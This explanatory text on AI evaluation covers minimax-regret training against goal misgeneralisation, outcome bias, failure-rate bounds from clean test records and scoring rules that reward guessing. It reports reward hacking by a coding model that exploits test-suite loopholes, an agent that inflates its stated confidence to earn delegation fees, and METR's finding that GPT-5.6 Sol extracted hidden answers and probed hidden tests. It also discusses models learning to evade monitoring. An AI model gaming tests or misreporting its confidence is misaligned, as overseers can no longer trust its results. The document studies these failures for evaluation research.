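| Go to the cheese | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The corner policy has the higher training average, because failing completely in one level out of 1,000 lowers the average less than the cheese policy's slight slowness in every level. The cheese policy would have the higher average only if more than 1 per cent of training levels had the cheese outside the corner. The cheese policy has the smaller maximum regret, however rare those levels are.

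Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They call a level *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the unintended goal earns a return on the intended goal more than $C$ below the best possible. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training can be relied on only to bring the average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

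The first theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could produce a policy that pursues the unintended goal perfectly after deployment and falls short of the best intended return by more than $\beta C$. Such a policy can do as well as any other on the non-distinguishing levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on the training average. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

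The second theorem is that a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, whatever mixture of levels it meets. In the model, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in all of them and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has

$$G(\pi;\theta)\le\varepsilon \;\text{ for every level } \theta, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \sum_\theta \Lambda(\theta)\,G(\pi;\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

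for any probabilities $\Lambda$, where $G$ is regret. The proof is easy because the condition is so strong. A policy that is nearly optimal in every level has no bad levels for a new mixture to favour. If the policy can't see everything about the level, the guarantee weakens by the regret that even the best fixed policy would have.

Maximising the worst return doesn't distinguish between the two policies in the table if walls surround the cheese in one level, because every policy scores 0 there and both have the same worst return. The regret in that level is 0, since no policy could have done better, so the level doesn't affect a choice based on regret.

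Standard training also depends on how often the designer includes each level, which works like a prior over what the system will meet. Minimising the largest regret doesn't require these frequencies, so the designer doesn't have to guess how often the cheese will move, but must still include levels in which it does.

### Searching for rare levels

A program called an *adversary* chooses training levels where it estimates that the current policy has high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses more levels with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with random sampling. Prioritised level replay trains again on the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps.

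In three maze tasks, between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. Random sampling produced the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 per cent in two tasks and about 1 per cent in the third. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1 per cent. ACCEL, when given exact regrets, was robust in all three tasks even at 0.001 per cent.

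The exact regrets came from a program that solved each maze, but most real tasks can't be solved this way. A more practical estimate subtracts the policy's current average return in a level from its best return so far in that level. This estimate is too low where the policy has never done well. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a level, its best and current returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 instead of 1.

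This problem occurred in one of the tasks, where the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was worthwhile, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used estimated regrets.

The method depends on two further assumptions. First, the adversary must be able to produce levels that separate the goals. When no sampled level did so, ACCEL could succeed only if its changes could create such levels. Second, the reward must be correct even in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. The vacuum cleaner that scored 8 by dumping its dirt and 2 by only cleaning has a regret of 6 when it only cleans, so this training would teach it to dump.

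### A coding model's picture of its evaluator

Reinforcement learning can also teach a system how a faulty evaluator works. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The model could, for example, replace the right answer with an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete suite, not used in training, measured whether the code worked. The paper counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

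At successive points in training, the experimenters showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass the evaluator without solving the task. The model saw no test results. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5. The table gives the training step at which each measure passed a threshold of 0.25.

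| Measure | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the evaluator will accept | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

By the end of training, the model passed the incomplete suite 86 per cent of the time, but its pass rate on the complete suite had fallen to 12 per cent from a peak of 49 per cent near step 100. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 per cent of the sample hacks as correct solutions. At step 200, it treated 14 per cent as correct and identified 74 per cent as wrong.

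The answers helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5 per cent of the time, those that did well on all three questions were hacking 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25 per cent.

The model is told about a limited evaluator and asked for a way to fool it, so the questions measure what it can explain when prompted and don't establish that it thinks about this unprompted. Beigi and colleagues have some evidence that this ability contributes to hacking. When they removed the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activity, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points and coding accuracy hardly changed. The removal also increased ordinary failures, so they do not recommend it as a remedy.

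At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40 per cent, the reward was switched from the incomplete suite to the complete one. Hacking fell to 3 per cent, but the share of sample hacks on which the model answered all three questions well stayed at about 73 per cent. When the incomplete suite was restored 80 steps later, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour before this second change would have thought the problem solved.

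This model had learned much about its evaluator, but it was not necessarily a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. During the experiment, it did not have to choose between a correct program that the tests would reject and a wrong one that they would accept. Its behaviour is consistent with either a goal of passing tests or one of obtaining reward.

A model that learns reward hacking on one task may also behave differently on others. Beigi and colleagues cite 2025 studies by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, in which models trained on exploitable tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. At each checkpoint, they asked their own model questions unrelated to coding and measured how often its answers were misaligned. They also measured the share of sample hacks on which the model answered all three evaluator questions well. This share accounted for 77 per cent of the variation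 in the misalignment rate between checkpoints, and it began to rise about 45 steps before that rate did.

Both measures rise during training, so something else that changed over the same period could have caused both increases. Beigi and colleagues think the 45-step lead counts against a shared trend, but a common cause that affected one measure sooner than the other would produce the same lead. A better test would be to ask the model the unrelated questions after the switch to the complete suite, when it had nearly stopped hacking but could still explain how to do it.

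## Judging a system by its results or by its decisions

Beigi and colleagues accurately measured a 3 per cent hacking rate for their coding model under a complete test suite, but that rate was a poor guide to what the model would do under other tests. An evaluator has to infer from a system's past results how it decides and what it will do next, and people do this badly even in simple cases.

### Outcome bias

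Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, define *outcome bias* as letting a result affect one's judgement of a decision when the result has no bearing on how good the decision was. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. When the experimenters asked eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

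The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles with stated odds. A man chooses between $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

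The bias can lead people to prefer the worse decision-maker. In the last experiment, a fellow student draws cards on the participant's behalf, and a red card wins $20 for each of them. The student draws first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense only after a black card, because a red card suggests that the first deck has more red cards than an ordinary one. When the student won both times, and so had switched after a red card, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, and so had switched after a black card, three became more willing and 12 less.

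Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, so their ratings may reflect a different standard, like the philosophers' actual-outcome standard, as much as an error in reasoning.

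Results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything the decision-maker knew, but a judge who lacks that information can reasonably take a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker ignored a known danger, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge. People who evaluate trained models are often in this position because they cannot read the model's beliefs directly, so they need to know how much they can infer from a given set of results.

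### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a system earns 5 units on every run but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of losing 10,000. The expected loss from that risk is 10 units a run, so the system loses 5 units a run on average. But a tester who runs it 100 times has a 90.5% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the large loss. The tester would then record an average gain of 5 and prefer this system to a harmless one that earns 3.

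If the failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. This means that a system with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, which would depend on a prior. After 100 clean runs the bound is about 3 per cent, so the expected loss in the example could still be as high as 300 units a run. Getting that figure below 1 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

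Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this 1983 rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures users will meet by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At 1 in 174, a million queries would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

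Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a model is a risky one or a safer one with half the harm rate. If the risky model's harm rate is 1 in 100, 520 clean answers reduce the odds that the model is the risky one by a factor of about 14. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, they reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Even one harmful answer in 520 can favour the safer model, because at a rate of 1 in 100 the risky model would be expected to give about five.

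A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can be more informative than a longer test. In Kaur's illustration, an expert's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by 9. If the campaign succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Readers therefore need to know how often an attack works on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones. Testers also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert chooses each attempt based on the result of the last.

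The $3/n$ rule assumes independent runs, but prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Testers can also mislead themselves by repeating a test until the model passes. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent will pass a set of 299 prompts about 5 per cent of the time, so after 20 such sets there is a 64 per cent chance that it has passed at least one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers who check results as they go a bound on the chance of a previously unseen kind of failure. They stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

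That method also assumes that each test input is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and a bound on failures in testing applies to use only if the conditions match. Let $w$ be the share of use that resembles the test. After $n$ clean runs, the most an evaluator can say about the failure rate in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} \;\le\; w\,\frac{3}{n} + (1-w).$$

If 1 per cent of use is unlike anything in the test, the bound stays above 1 per cent however large $n$ becomes. Kaur measured the text similarity between two benchmarks and 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because most of the queries were ordinary.

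### Scores that reward guessing

A score can also change the behaviour it measures, because developers train systems to raise it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a system is 20 per cent confident of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 and admitting that it doesn't know scores 0, so it guesses. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing is 0.2 × 1 - 0.8 × 3 = -2.2, so admitting that it doesn't know is better.

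In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring models by their results helps to explain why they keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

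Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, the guesser scores 76 and the abstainer scores 70. With 3 points deducted for each error, the guesser's 24 errors would reduce its score to 76 - 72 = 4, while the abstainer would still score 70.

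Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A system whose chance of being right is $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 0.9 makes it cost 9. They want these penalties in the established benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucination would leave developers with the same reasons to reward guessing everywhere else. The ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but this varies so much between uses that they settle for a somewhat arbitrary threshold stated openly.

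Their explanation rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks, so it does not establish how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. The effect of a penalty also depends on the system's confidence, which may be wrong. If a model is 80 per cent confident in answers that are right 20 per cent of the time, the expected score calculated from its confidence is 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2 points per answer, so it answers and loses 2.2 points on average. Those losses would discourage such answers during training, but they only lower the score when a finished model is tested.

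### Training models to state their confidence

A threshold separates answers from abstentions without asking how confident the system is. A *proper scoring rule* scores the stated confidence itself, in such a way that the true probability gets the best average score. One example is the Brier score, which deducts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the system states $q$, the expected deduction is

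$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability $q$ equals $p$, the actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 0.2 and 0.8 for claiming certainty.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies such rules to language models. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the method, the model gives an answer and states its confidence in it, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule. For a particular class of these rules, the reward provably favours both the most probable answer and an honest statement of confidence.

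The choice of scoring rule affects whether a system can gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose. With 1 point for a right answer and the Brier deduction, an honestly reported answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so a likelier answer always earns more. This is not true if the deduction is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. An honestly reported answer with even odds then earns 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19 on average, so the system would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence in it, which earns 0.

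Log loss works when the model does not choose the answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), a model writes a passage, and a reader, or another model in the reader's place, uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the right answer. Calibration is guaranteed only if training reaches the maximum reward, though in practice classifiers trained with log loss have tended to be well calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the usual reward of 1 or 0 will produce overconfident models, because it depends only on accuracy.

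Proper scoring rules can fail if the system gains from what people do with its forecast. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that states its confidence in a task and earns a fee whenever the user delegates the task, whether or not it succeeds. The user sees the agent's result only after delegating. They prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-period version of their model. If the user trusted every report, the agent could claim high confidence in a hard task, and its failure would look like bad luck.

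They then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true chance of success, so any distortion had to come from the incentive. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this reporting eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation, and most of the loss remains even if the user understands exactly how the model reports. The game builds in a conflict of interest, so the 56 per cent figure does not estimate how often deployed assistants exaggerate. Still, the result shows evaluators that poor calibration may come from what a system is rewarded for, even when the system has accurate odds.

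### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

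METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

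| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three figures come from the same evaluation, and the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. Which one to use depends on what the tasks were meant to measure. Cheating is a failure if the aim is to find out how much work the model will do within the rules, but a tester who wants to know how well it can break into a system may be looking for the ability to extract the hidden code. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may also understate the model's programming skill, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

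Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR therefore regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty over how to treat the attempts, since the first ends at 40 hours and the last estimate starts at 270. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

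METR was measuring the model's capability, but the cheating is also evidence about its alignment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the measured rate of cheating could therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

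### Alignment by aim and alignment by outcome

People who call a system "aligned" may mean that it has the right aim or that it has good effects. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such an AI could still do a great deal of harm by misunderstanding an instruction or getting its facts wrong. Under an outcome definition, an AI is aligned if its effects are good, or at least not disastrous, by the standards of the people it affects. Marklund and colleagues' measure of catastrophic performance is of this second type because it scores what happens, regardless of what the agent was pursuing.

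Two versions of the cleaning robot show how far the definitions can differ. One has the designer's objective but wrongly estimates that 95 per cent of floors are sealed. The other maximises dirt removed and has a sensor that detects sealed floors perfectly.

| Robot | Has the designer's aim | Average intended value | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right objective, false belief | yes | -2 | 7 once it learns that 60 per cent of floors are sealed |
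| Dirt removed, seal sensor | no | 8.8 | -2 if the sensor fails and it knows the true 60 per cent |

The first robot is aligned by Christiano's definition even though it ruins floors, and the second is not, even though it serves its owner perfectly as long as the sensor works.

The table also contains the best argument for defining alignment by aim. Better information fixes the first robot, while the second does well only when the same action happens to serve both its objective and the designer's. An observer can predict from the robots' aims how their results will change, but not from their past averages alone. Engineers can also use the definition to identify what to repair, since more capability tends to help a system with the right aim but can make one with the wrong aim more dangerous.

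It is hard to find out what a system is trying to do. Langosco and colleagues could test whether their agent was heading for the coin or the end of the level only because they had thought of both possibilities. Some trained systems may have no stable aim. Outcomes are easier to observe, and they matter to the people affected whatever the cause. An owner whose floor is ruined gains nothing from learning that the robot had the right objective. A regulator who considered good intentions sufficient would have no grounds for stopping the first robot.

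An outcome definition must specify whether it uses realised or average outcomes. If it uses realised outcomes, the first robot is aligned on a sealed floor and misaligned on an unsealed one, although the robot itself hasn't changed. Using average outcomes avoids this problem but makes the definition depend on the frequency of rare harms, which tests measure badly. The outcome definition is more useful than one based on the system's aim when deciding about a fixed system in familiar conditions, where failures are common enough to measure. The aim matters more when conditions will change, when the system will become more capable, or when it may behave well only while someone is checking.

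### What an evaluation should report

The three-part split of the robot's shortfall separated the effects of luck, beliefs and proxy. An evaluator who wants to separate luck, competence and aim in the same way needs different evidence for each.

| Possible explanation of a result | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| Luck | number of independent trials, number of failures, upper bound on the failure rate, size of the worst plausible loss, rule for ending the test |
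| Competence | what the system knew, its forecast before each run, how often such forecasts were right, how the test performs on a model known to have the ability |
| Aim | proxy and intended scores for the same runs, results in cases where the two disagree, results under each treatment of cheating, signs that the system recognised the test |

Published evaluations often lack even the figures in the first row. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

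A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the samples were harmful. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but a reader cannot work it out from the figures that Kaur found in the card.

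The definition of failure can also change which model looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds any failure to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. The open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 per cent of the time. Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse 14.14 per cent of the time. Reporting each category separately lets readers apply their own definition. For similar reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and governance separately instead of combining them in one safety score.

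Forecasts help to separate competence from luck only if the evaluator collects them before the run and does not reward high confidence. Evidence of what a system is aiming for is the hardest to obtain, because a system that recognises a test may behave as intended in every case the evaluator devises. METR saw substantial signs that Sol was aware of being tested. It believes a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether a developer's training is only teaching models to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
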